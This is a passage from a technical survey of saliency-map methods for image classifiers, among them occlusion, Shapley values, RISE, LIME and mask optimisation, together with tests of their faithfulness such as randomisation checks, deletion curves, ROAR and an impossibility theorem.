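They then used the maps in training. For each of 8,080 questions, people had drawn a box around the part of the image needed for the answer. The model wrote eight answers per question, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward combined correctness, the required format, and the share of the map's total that fell inside the box. For the larger of two models, that share rose from 19.3% to 30.1%. The same model reached 25.3% after similar training without the map reward, and its average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5% lower than with it.

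The gain in accuracy suggests that the reward improved how the model handles images. The rise from 19.3% to 30.1% is weaker evidence, because it measures what the training rewarded. The maps cover only direct contributions, so a map could shift into the box while information from outside it still reached the answer indirectly. Gong and colleagues ran the deletion test before this training, so that test can't rule this out. A more direct test would be to cover the area outside the box and check whether the trained model's answers change less than the original model's.

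The reward also compares the map with people's expectations, not with the model's reasoning. If the question is whether it is raining, and the model relies on the wet pavement but the box surrounds an umbrella, a faithful map would get a low reward. Training might teach the model to use the umbrella, or merely to produce a map that marks it, and the overlap score would rise either way.

Maps are better evidence about a network when they played no part in training it. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, trained one copy of a vision transformer on the names of bird species and another on captions, then trained both to classify the birds. Captions didn't improve accuracy, but the caption-trained copy's maps lay more on beaks, wings and other labelled parts and less on the background, under both rollout and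 a gradient-weighted version of it. Masking the patches its maps ranked highest also reduced that copy's confidence more, which the position of the highlights alone could not have shown.

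## Saliency maps from covering parts of the image

Kibria and Lafond masked patches to check finished maps, but masking can also produce a map. The investigator covers part of the image, runs the network again and records how far the class score falls. The basic method needs no access to weights, gradients or activations, so it works even when the investigator can only query the model. But the network needs a value for every pixel, so covering a region means replacing its pixels with other values, which can also affect the score.

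### Sliding a patch across the image

Zeiler and Fergus moved their grey square over a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the network's prediction changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball". Other researchers have used a square of random pixel values instead of a grey one, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016).

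The size of the patch can determine whether the map shows anything. For the two-pixel image (1, 1), a black patch that covers one pixel leaves the score at 1, so the map is blank, while a patch that covers both lowers it to 0. In a photograph, a small square can hide one of a dog's eyes but not both. A square large enough to hide both also hides the nose, so the map can't show which of these features mattered.

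### Redundant evidence and Shapley values

The blank map of (1, 1) is accurate, because neither pixel was necessary, but it could easily suggest that neither mattered. Real classifiers behave similarly. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports images in which a small patch was enough for the network to recognise the object, yet removing that patch didn't lower the network's confidence. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) calls this effect model saturation.

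Softmax can add to the problem. If there are two classes and one's score is 10 higher than the other's, its probability is 0.99995, and a patch that cuts the difference to 7 lowers the probability only to 0.9991. Recording raw scores would reveal the change, but it wouldn't help with the two-pixel classifier, whose raw score is itself saturated.

Shapley values deal with redundancy by covering regions in every combination. Let v(S) be the score when only the regions in the set S are visible, |S| the number of regions in S, and M the total number of regions. Region i gets

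φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. For the left pixel of (1, 1) there are two such sets, each with a weight of 1/2. Uncovering the left pixel raises the score from 0 to 1 if the right pixel is covered, and doesn't change it if the right pixel is visible. The left pixel therefore gets 0.5, and so does the right.

Suppose a class scores 1 if the nose and at least one of two eyes are visible, and 0 otherwise. Covering one part at a time gives the nose a score of 1 and each eye 0, so the eyes look irrelevant. The Shapley values are 0.67 for the nose and 0.17 for each eye. Each eye still ranks low because redundant parts share the credit. If any one of twenty bricks were enough for the class "wall", each brick would have a Shapley value of only 0.05.

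Shapley values, like integrated gradients, give the same map of (1, 1) for the two-pixel classifier and for the product x₁x₂, but covering one pixel at a time distinguishes them.

Exact Shapley values need the score for every combination of regions. With 49 regions, that is 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion runs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, therefore proposed SHAP, a definition of these values for model predictions with several ways to approximate them. They also proved that, among explanations that give each region a number and add these up, only Shapley values have three properties:

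- The numbers, plus a constant, add up to the model's output.
- A region that is already missing gets 0.
- If a model changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is visible, its number doesn't fall.

The proof takes v(S) as given, so it doesn't settle what should fill the covered regions.

### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover random combinations of regions. Let f be the probability of the class, I the image, and M₁ to M_N the masks, which are 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it turns black. The value of pixel λ is

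S(λ) ≈ [1 / (N · E[M])] Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ),

where ⊙ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the probability that a pixel stays visible. The map is thus an average of the masks, each weighted by the score it leaves. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, if the masks contain only zeros and ones, a pixel's value is simply the average score over the masks that keep it.

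The four possible masks for (1, 1) give scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1. Both masks that keep the left pixel give a score of 1, so its value is 1, as is the right pixel's. RISE therefore detects the redundant evidence that a one-pixel patch misses. However, its values aren't shares of the score. A third pixel that the classifier ignored would get 0.75, the average over all masks, so only the differences within a map are informative.

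To make a mask, Petsiuk and colleagues switch each cell of a 7-by-7 grid on or off at random, smoothly enlarge the grid until it is slightly larger than the image, and crop it at a random position. They use a grid because masking every pixel independently would allow far too many combinations and could trigger adversarial effects. In one photograph of sheep, ResNet-50 also predicted a cow, and RISE's map for "cow" marked the black sheep.

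The maps can be noisy because they come from a sample of masks. Suppose the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 4,000 masks, about 2,000 keep a given pixel, and the average over these has a standard error of 0.3/√2000, or about 0.007. Halving that error takes four times as many masks.

### Fitting a simple model to the responses

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which summarises the network's responses with a weighted sum.

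1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. Grey out random sets of superpixels and record the class probability f(z) for each altered image. Here zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it isn't.
3. Choose the weights of g(z) = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ to minimise Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]². The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) makes an altered image count less the greater its distance D from the original.
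4. Show the superpixels with the largest positive weights.

If the four versions of (1, 1) count equally, the best fit is g = 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂. This gives both pixels credit, but it predicts 1.25 for the uncovered image, whose actual score is 1, because no weighted sum can represent a rule in which either pixel alone is enough for the full score.

The choice of σ also affects the map. If each covered pixel divides an image's influence on the fit by ten, the four versions have influences of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the fitted weights drop from 0.5 to 0.09. They drop because the only evidence that the pixels matter comes from the version with both covered, which now has very little influence.

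Lundberg and Lee found the factors that make this regression return Shapley values:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)],

where k is the number of visible regions and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose them. With four regions, the factor is 0.25 for images with one or three visible and 0.125 for images with two. An almost fully covered image therefore counts as much as an almost intact one, which is not the case in LIME. The factor is infinite for the fully covered and fully visible images, so the fit must match both exactly. For (1, 1), this gives 0.5 per pixel and correctly predicts 1 for the uncovered image. Kernel SHAP estimates the same regression from a sample of combinations.

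Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour can't appear in a LIME map. If a model classifies sepia photographs as "retro", the evidence is the colour of the whole image, which no set of superpixels contains. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random sampling and fitting make LIME's explanations uncertain, which a single map doesn't show.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient region

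Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for one informative mask instead of averaging over many. They adjust the mask by gradient descent, so this method does need access to the network's gradients. In what they call the deletion game, they look for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse. They minimise

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(x, m),

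where m is 1 for unchanged pixels and 0 for fully blurred ones, ‖1 − m‖₁ is the area removed, and f(x, m) is the probability that remains. In the preservation game, they look for the smallest region that keeps the probability high. For (1, 1), the deletion game has to remove both pixels, while the preservation game needs to keep only one, and it could be either.

As in activation maximisation, an unrestricted search finds patterns that exploit the network's weaknesses. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp shapes to the sky instead of removing a pole. To counter this, Fong and Vedaldi used a coarse mask, a smoothness penalty and small random shifts, which are similar to the remedies used for synthesised images. They also checked another method's saliency map, which highlighted a truck's back bumper, by hiding the bumper. This raised the probability of "truck"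 from 0.717 to 0.850.

The learned mask depends on λ, which has no natural value. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) therefore fixed the mask's area. They searched for the best mask at each of six sizes, from 5% to 80% of the image, and picked the smallest one that scored at least as high as the full image. In one example, keeping about 15% of the photograph and blurring the rest gave a higher score than the whole photograph.

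A search for one sufficient region can miss others that are also sufficient. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) placed two synthesised patches on a background of noise and optimised them so that either patch alone gave the same score as both. Fong and colleagues' method marked only one. This correctly identifies a sufficient region, but it would mislead someone who took the unmarked patch to be irrelevant.

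Shitole, Li and colleagues (*One Explanation is Not Enough*, 2020) searched for several regions per image. They divided photographs into 49 patches and called a set of patches sufficient if VGG kept at least 90% of its confidence when given only those patches. They added one patch at a time, keeping the best combinations at each step. This search found a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer in about 80% of ImageNet's validation images. Grad-CAM and I-GOS, another method that learns masks, found one in about 50%, so a method's failure to find a small region is weak evidence that none exists.

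It is less clear how many photographs have several separate sufficient regions. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sufficient regions per image that share no patches. But their breakdown by image shows two or more such regions in only 18% of images, which implies an average of about 1.2. They display the alternatives as a graph, with the sufficient regions at the top and, below each one, the confidence left after removing another patch.

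### The cost in network runs

The table shows the number of runs needed to make one map, using settings from the papers above. The figure for the sliding patch and the lower one for LIME come from Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Settings | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image | 441 |
| LIME | 1,000 to 5,000 altered images | 1,000 to 5,000 |
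| RISE | 4,000 masks for VGG-16, 8,000 for ResNet-50 | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 49 regions | about 563 trillion |
| Kernel SHAP | a sample of combinations | set by the investigator |
| Learned mask (2017) | 300 steps | 300, each with a backward pass |
| Masks of fixed area (2019) | 1,600 steps for each of six areas | 9,600, each with a backward pass |

A plain gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas LIME in 2016 needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an Inception network. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) describes a faster alternative that trains a second network to predict the mask in a single run. The map then also depends on how well the second network has learned to predict masks.

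### What fills the hole

Filling the covered area with a uniform color can create evidence that wasn't in the original image. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a uniform background for a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often infer the details of a small blurred region from its surroundings, so the map may understate that region's importance.

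Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the fill affects a network's predictions. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs, and ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". After they hid a quarter of the image, most of its new predictions had little to do with the original one. A fall in a class's score could therefore mean that the covered patch contained evidence for that class, or that the black squares were evidence for another.

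They also made LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours. The top patches for two colours matched hardly more often than randomly chosen patches would, so any single map largely reflected the choice of colour.

Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing made its predictions much more stable, but maps of the retrained network don't necessarily explain the original one. With vision transformers, it is simpler to leave out the vectors of the hidden patches, so nothing has to replace them. When patches were missing from a photograph of a flatworm, a small vision transformer still predicted "flatworm" or something similar, such as "sea slug". Its LIME maps can't vary with the fill colour because there is none, but this consistency doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. Removing the patches its maps ranked highest changed its predictions faster than removing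 random ones, which is better evidence of faithfulness.

### Filling the hole with a generated image

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) used a generative model to fill the covered part of the image with plausible content. They compared six fills: the average colour, a blur, random colours, the average of nearby visible pixels, and the output of two generative networks. With the strongest generator, the smallest share of the map fell outside the box around the object. They treat highlights outside the box as artefacts, but some could be correct, since classifiers also use backgrounds. Each map took about a minute to compute on one graphics processor.

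Realistic filling also changes what the map measures. Suppose a classifier's score is just x₁, and the two pixels always have the same value in photographs. If we cover the left pixel of (1, 1), a good generator fills it with white because the right pixel is white. The score doesn't change, so the only pixel the classifier uses gets no importance. Similarly, a generator might replace a car's covered wheel with another wheel. The map then shows which regions contain information that their surroundings lack, but the network may rely on other regions as well.

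Shapley values also depend on the choice of fill. In this example, suppose all-black and all-white images are equally common. If the fill takes the visible pixel into account, both pixels get 0.25, including the one that the classifier ignores. If the fill is drawn at random regardless of the visible pixel, they get 0.5 and 0, which matches the classifier's formula, but the classifier is sometimes run on images, such as (1, 0), that never occur. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the first kind of fill, but their practical approximations assume that regions are independent, which leads to the second. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only if the regions really are independent. In their 2026 survey, they ask researchers to report such choices along with the map.

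### Captions and large image encoders

Covering methods also work on models that generate text about images, because f can be the probability of a word. Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a captioning model, with f as the probability of each word given the image and the words before it. They got separate maps for the words "horse" and "carriage" in the same caption.

The output can also be the activation of an internal feature, as in the RISE maps that Colin and colleagues made in 2026 for the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP.

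## Tests of whether a saliency map reflects the network

Saliency methods often produce different maps for the same photograph, and there is usually no correct map to compare them with. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly. They change the network and check that the map changes too, remove the pixels that the map marks and measure how the class score changes, or build tasks in which only one part of the image can determine the answer. All of these tests also measure things other than how faithfully the map reflects the network.

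### Replacing the learned weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers and compared the maps of the same image before and after. They started at the output layer and worked down until no learned weights remained. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and kept the learned weights in the others. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. Their network memorised the training images with over 95% accuracy, but such a network does no better than chance on new ones. A map that stays the same after either change can't explain what the original network learned about the relation between images and labels.

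"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether saliency maps change when a trained network's weights are replaced with random numbers. The largest network it tested was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, which it randomised in 17 stages. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed a great deal, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same, even when all the weights were random.

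For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the absolute values in the maps still resembled the originals. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A six-pixel image shows how both can be true. Suppose the image is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the gradient is (1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1) in the trained network and (−1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1) in the random one. Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 1, −1, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 1, 1, −1, −1), and the correlation between these maps is 0. But if we take absolute values, both maps become (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), which is the image itself. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed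 that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map whatever the weights are. It also found that the conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a network. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled that output most. The researchers also explained why even a network with a single random filter can produce edges in a gradient map. If the filter is 3 by 3 pixels and the network adds up its responses after a ReLU, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby filter positions are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map even without training.

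### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the randomisation test. If a picture contains only one centred object, even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object. The maps before and after randomisation could then agree because both correctly highlight it. They deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits in a standard collection and trained a network to report whether that part was missing. On intact digits, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and one with random weights.

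They show a few example maps and report no similarity scores, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. The examples don't help someone interpret the map for a photograph of one centred dog, because that map would probably look much the same if the network had learned nothing.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the similarity measure and to the order of the layers. One common measure is the structural similarity index. For two map patches A and B with equal averages, it reduces to

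(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.001, a covariance of 0.02 gives an index of 0.51, and a covariance of 0 gives 0.01. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise every time would therefore pass with an almost perfect score. Plain gradient maps are noisy, so some of their success in this test may come from the noise.

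Randomising from the output downwards also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If these layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the class score can't depend on it, whatever the weights above, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Suppose two units with activations of 5 and 1 feed a neuron through random weights drawn from a normal distribution around zero. When the stronger unit's contribution is positive, the weaker unit's contribution exceeds it only about 6% of the time. In networks with skip connections, the class scores can also stay similar. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should barely have changed.

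These arguments explain why maps can resemble the originals while part of the network is intact. They don't explain as well why the guided backpropagation maps still looked the same at the end of Adebayo and colleagues' procedure, when every weight was random.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In each photograph, they replaced the 30 patches ranked most important by the saliency map with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation, which does badly on the randomisation test, clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on the removal test. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, and not to rank the methods whose maps do.

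Developers can also modify a method so that it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients of all the class scores instead of using only one, and removes pixels that lose the comparison between classes. With this change, gradient times input and relevance propagation both pass. The test remains popular. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer designed to be interpretable. The transformer's maps changed after randomisation, but the change was smaller when measured by one kind of correlation than by another.

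### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes pixels or patches in the map's order of importance, records the class probability after each step, and computes the area under the resulting curve. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall sharply early on, so a small area is good. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, popularised both tests.

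Suppose an image has four regions, A to D, and the class probability is 0.1 + 0.5A + 0.2B + 0.1C, where each letter is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it isn't. Region D has no effect. Joining the recorded points with straight lines gives these areas for deletion:

| Order of removal | None removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | All removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
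| D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| average over all orders | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The correct order gets the smallest area because the regions contribute independently. When evidence is redundant, the test can fail to distinguish between maps. For the two-pixel image (1, 1), the score stays at 1 when either pixel is removed and falls to 0 when both are, so every map gets the same area.

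The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels, as it does for maps made by covering parts of an image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this effect on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They turned patches black or white, set them to the lowest intensity in the scan, or excluded them from the transformer's attention, which requires no replacement. The table gives deletion areas for four of the methods they tested and for a random order.

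| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Excluded from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method did noticeably better than a random order. The patches were darker than anything in the test scans, and the network's confidence collapsed wherever they were placed. When patches were excluded from attention instead, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout (attention rollout weighted by the gradients of a class) did far better than a random order. Which of the two ranked first varied between columns, but their confidence intervals overlap throughout, so that part of the change in ranking may be due to chance.

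Poolpol and colleagues found another source of unfair comparisons. Ordinary attention rollout gives every class the same map, while Grad-CAM makes a map specific to the class being tested. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than ordinary rollout's 0.413, so much of its advantage had come from using the class. The study covers only one network, and the ranking of methods may differ for others. That network classified only 57% of 116 test scans correctly, but this doesn't invalidate the study, since a map can faithfully reflect a poor classifier.

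### A classifier on which two tests disagree

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained a small convolutional network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, and tested its Grad-CAM maps. When they randomised the classifier's head and final stage, the maps became almost uniform, so the maps passed that test. In the deletion test, on 200 images, a lower area is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.356 and its variant Grad-CAM++ scored 0.340, both worse than the 0.225 from removing pixels at random. In the insertion test, where a higher area is better, they scored 0.932 and 0.925, slightly better than the 0.902 from a random order.

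The first two results are compatible. Randomisation shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but a map that depends on them can still rank the pixels badly.

Mandal and colleagues plausibly attribute the deletion result to the subject of the photographs. A leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over, so removing one compact area leaves plenty of evidence elsewhere. A hypothetical leaf of eight pixels in four pairs illustrates this. A pair shows a spot only if both of its pixels are visible, and one spot is enough for a score of 1. Removing the pixels pair by pair keeps the score at 1 until the seventh pixel is removed, for an area under the deletion curve of 0.81. Removing one pixel from each pair first brings the score to 0 after four pixels, for an area of 0.44. The scattered order therefore looks much more faithful than the compact one, even though all eight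 pixels matter equally.

Removing a random 30% of the pixels produces the same kind of image as restoring a random 70%. If both tests replace missing pixels in the same way, the random control should therefore get about the same area in each. It did in the breast MRI study, with 0.512 for deletion and 0.505 for insertion. For the leaf classifier, the areas were 0.225 and 0.902. Its two tests must also have treated missing pixels very differently, and the deletion test apparently did far more damage.

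Speckle may have caused the damage. Pixels removed at random leave dots all over the leaf, while pixels removed in the order of a Grad-CAM map leave one growing patch. Noise sharply reduces this network's accuracy, which fell from 99.57% to 67.33% at the third of five noise levels and to 20.16% at the fifth. So 0.225 may reflect the network's sensitivity to speckle more than where it finds evidence of disease. A better control would remove compact areas at random, for example by using each photograph's map on a different photograph. If the real maps outperformed that control, Mandal and colleagues' explanation would be much better supported.

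They conclude that insertion is the more informative test for photographs like these, and that deletion "does not separate" the maps from random removal. The deletion figures do separate them, but the maps do worse than random removal. The preference for insertion is also less convincing because it came after both results.

### How consistent the scores are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked the removal tests themselves. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and scored four saliency methods along with an edge detector on 10,000 test images. One score was the average fall in probability,

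AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 1 to L,

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals and L is the number of steps. When the most relevant pixels go first, a large fall is good. When the least relevant go first, a small fall is good.

The ranking depended heavily on the order of removal. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, either gradient times input or SHAP ranked best, depending on whether the removed pixels were replaced with the average colour or a random one. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, SHAP ranked third of the five and gradient times input last, both worse than a random order, while the edge detector was one of the two best. An edge detector gives low values to plain areas, where replacing a pixel with the average colour destroys little information, so it can do well without using any information about the network.

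Tomsett and colleagues then treated each image as a judge who ranks the saliency methods, and measured the agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. People often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which tends to rank at one end. The average over 10,000 images can still be precise, but it is a poor guide to which method will give the better map of a new photograph, which is what matters to someone relying on a single map.

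They also compared scores with one another, using an additional score that correlates each pixel's value in the map with the change in probability when that pixel alone is removed.

| Scores compared on the same maps | Rank correlation across images, by method |
|---|---|
| Single pixels, and most relevant first | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| Single pixels, and least relevant first | −0.22 to −0.09 |
| Most relevant first, and least relevant first | 0.11 to 0.77 |
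| Most relevant first, with two kinds of replacement | 0.57 to 0.77 |

The positive correlations in the third row mean that the two tests tend to disagree about which images have good maps, because a large fall is good in one test and bad in the other. Some images are probably easier to disturb, whatever one removes. The small negative values in the second row therefore show weak agreement.

Tomsett and colleagues used one network and removed at most 100 of 1,024 pixels, and they present their findings as an illustration of what can go wrong. Others have adopted their approach. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) changes how the network is trained to raise alpha, but scores that are reliable for a network trained this way may not be reliable for an ordinary one. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies adapted versions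 of two of the checks and notes that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be valid.

### Retraining after removal

Removing pixels from an image can lower a network's confidence either because evidence is gone or because the damaged image is unfamiliar. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate these causes. The investigator makes a saliency map of every training image, removes the most important pixels, and trains a new network with the same design on the damaged images. Because the new network has been trained on such images, a large loss of accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held information about the classes. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several saliency methods did hardly better than random rankings in this test. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020)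 reports that its own maps passed both ROAR and layer randomisation.

The test requires a lot of compute because of the retraining. It also evaluates each method as a whole, so it can't show whether any particular map is faithful. More seriously, it measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. Suppose two pixels always have the same value in the training images and the original network uses only the left one. A faithful map marks the left pixel. When that pixel is removed, the new network learns to use the right one, so accuracy doesn't fall and the faithful map fails the test.

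The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If a method marks round areas on balls and long ones on pencils, the new network can recognise the class from the grey patches alone. Poolpol and colleagues report that fixed replacement values can distort the results of such tests. This led to ROAD (remove and debias), which replaces the removed pixels with values that keep the image closer to the training data. ROAD reduces one source of error, but the choice of replacement still affects the score.

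### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers can test a map without removing parts of the image if they design the task so that they know in advance what the network has to use. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to images of handwritten digits. They trained one network to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit, and each reached 99% accuracy. On the same image, a correct map should mark the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Maps made with plain gradients and with guided backpropagation both did this.

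They also pasted together pairs of ImageNet photographs in varying positions. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other came from a group that included wok and baboon. The label was always the class from the first group. In an image of an espresso beside a baboon, both methods marked only the espresso for a network trained on these pairs. The methods marked both objects for a random network and for one trained only on ordinary ImageNet.

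This is the most direct evidence in favour of guided backpropagation, but it has limits. The task determines which object matters but not which parts of it, so a map could mark the rim of the cup when the network relies on the foam and still count as correct. The network trained on pairs was right about 77% of the time, so in some images it may have used the wrong photograph. The evidence again consists of selected examples. Khakzar and colleagues' images with two planted patches do establish what is sufficient for one network, but only on a background of noise.

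It is also uncertain whether success on an artificial task predicts success elsewhere. Tomsett and colleagues tried to produce correct maps by generating images from simple rules. This worked only for very simple networks, and the results didn't predict what happened with more complex ones.

### Stability under small changes

If two photographs look the same and the network gives them the same answer, one might expect similar maps. A common measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map E among all images within a small distance r of the original:

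max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Methods can differ a lot in how much their maps change between similar images. Between the images (0.5, 0.45) and (0.55, 0.5), the two-pixel classifier's gradient jumps to zero, but integrated gradients from a black baseline change only from (0.5, 0.45) to about (0.52, 0.48).

The gradient's jump is accurate, however, because the score does stop responding to the pixels at that point. A stable map can also be useless. A map that gives every pixel the same value never changes, and an edge detector's output changes little. Stability matters mainly to someone who wants to apply what one map shows to similar images. People can also exploit instability to alter a map.

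Kokhlikyan and colleagues smoothed the network instead of the saliency map. They replaced ReLU with Softplus, a similar function without a sharp corner, and max pooling with a smooth approximation. This could make explanations more reliable, as measured by comparing a map's predictions with the effects of actual changes to the input. But the explanations describe the smoothed network, which is the one of interest only if people also use it to classify images.

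### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large group of methods, we cannot safely infer from a pixel's positive value that brightening the pixel raises the class score, or even that the score depends on the pixel. Many people would make these inferences when reading a saliency map.

The theorem covers methods with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the credits add up to the difference in scores. The second is a form of linearity, which means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question, and that the network could be any of a wide range of functions,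 including ones made of a few linear pieces. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this last assumption.

An image with one pixel is enough to show why the theorem holds. Suppose the pixel's value x is 0.5 and its baseline is 0. One possible score function is 0.6x. Another rises from 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.3, then falls by 0.1 for each 0.1 increase in x. Both are 0 at the baseline and 0.3 at x = 0.5, so every complete method gives the pixel a credit of 0.3 in both cases. But brightening the pixel to 0.6 raises the first score to 0.36 and lowers the second to 0.2, and nobody could tell from the credit which would happen. A score that climbs to 0.4 at x = 0.3 and returns to 0 at x = 0.5 also gives the pixel no credit, although darkening it to 0.4 raises the score by 0.2. In a larger image whose score depends only on this pixel, linearity ensures that the credit stays the same.

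Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses the credits to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, both for the least favourable network. For every such test,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

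Ignoring the map and flipping a coin achieves 0.5 and 0.5, which reaches this limit. Without further assumptions about the network, no rule for reading the map can guarantee more.

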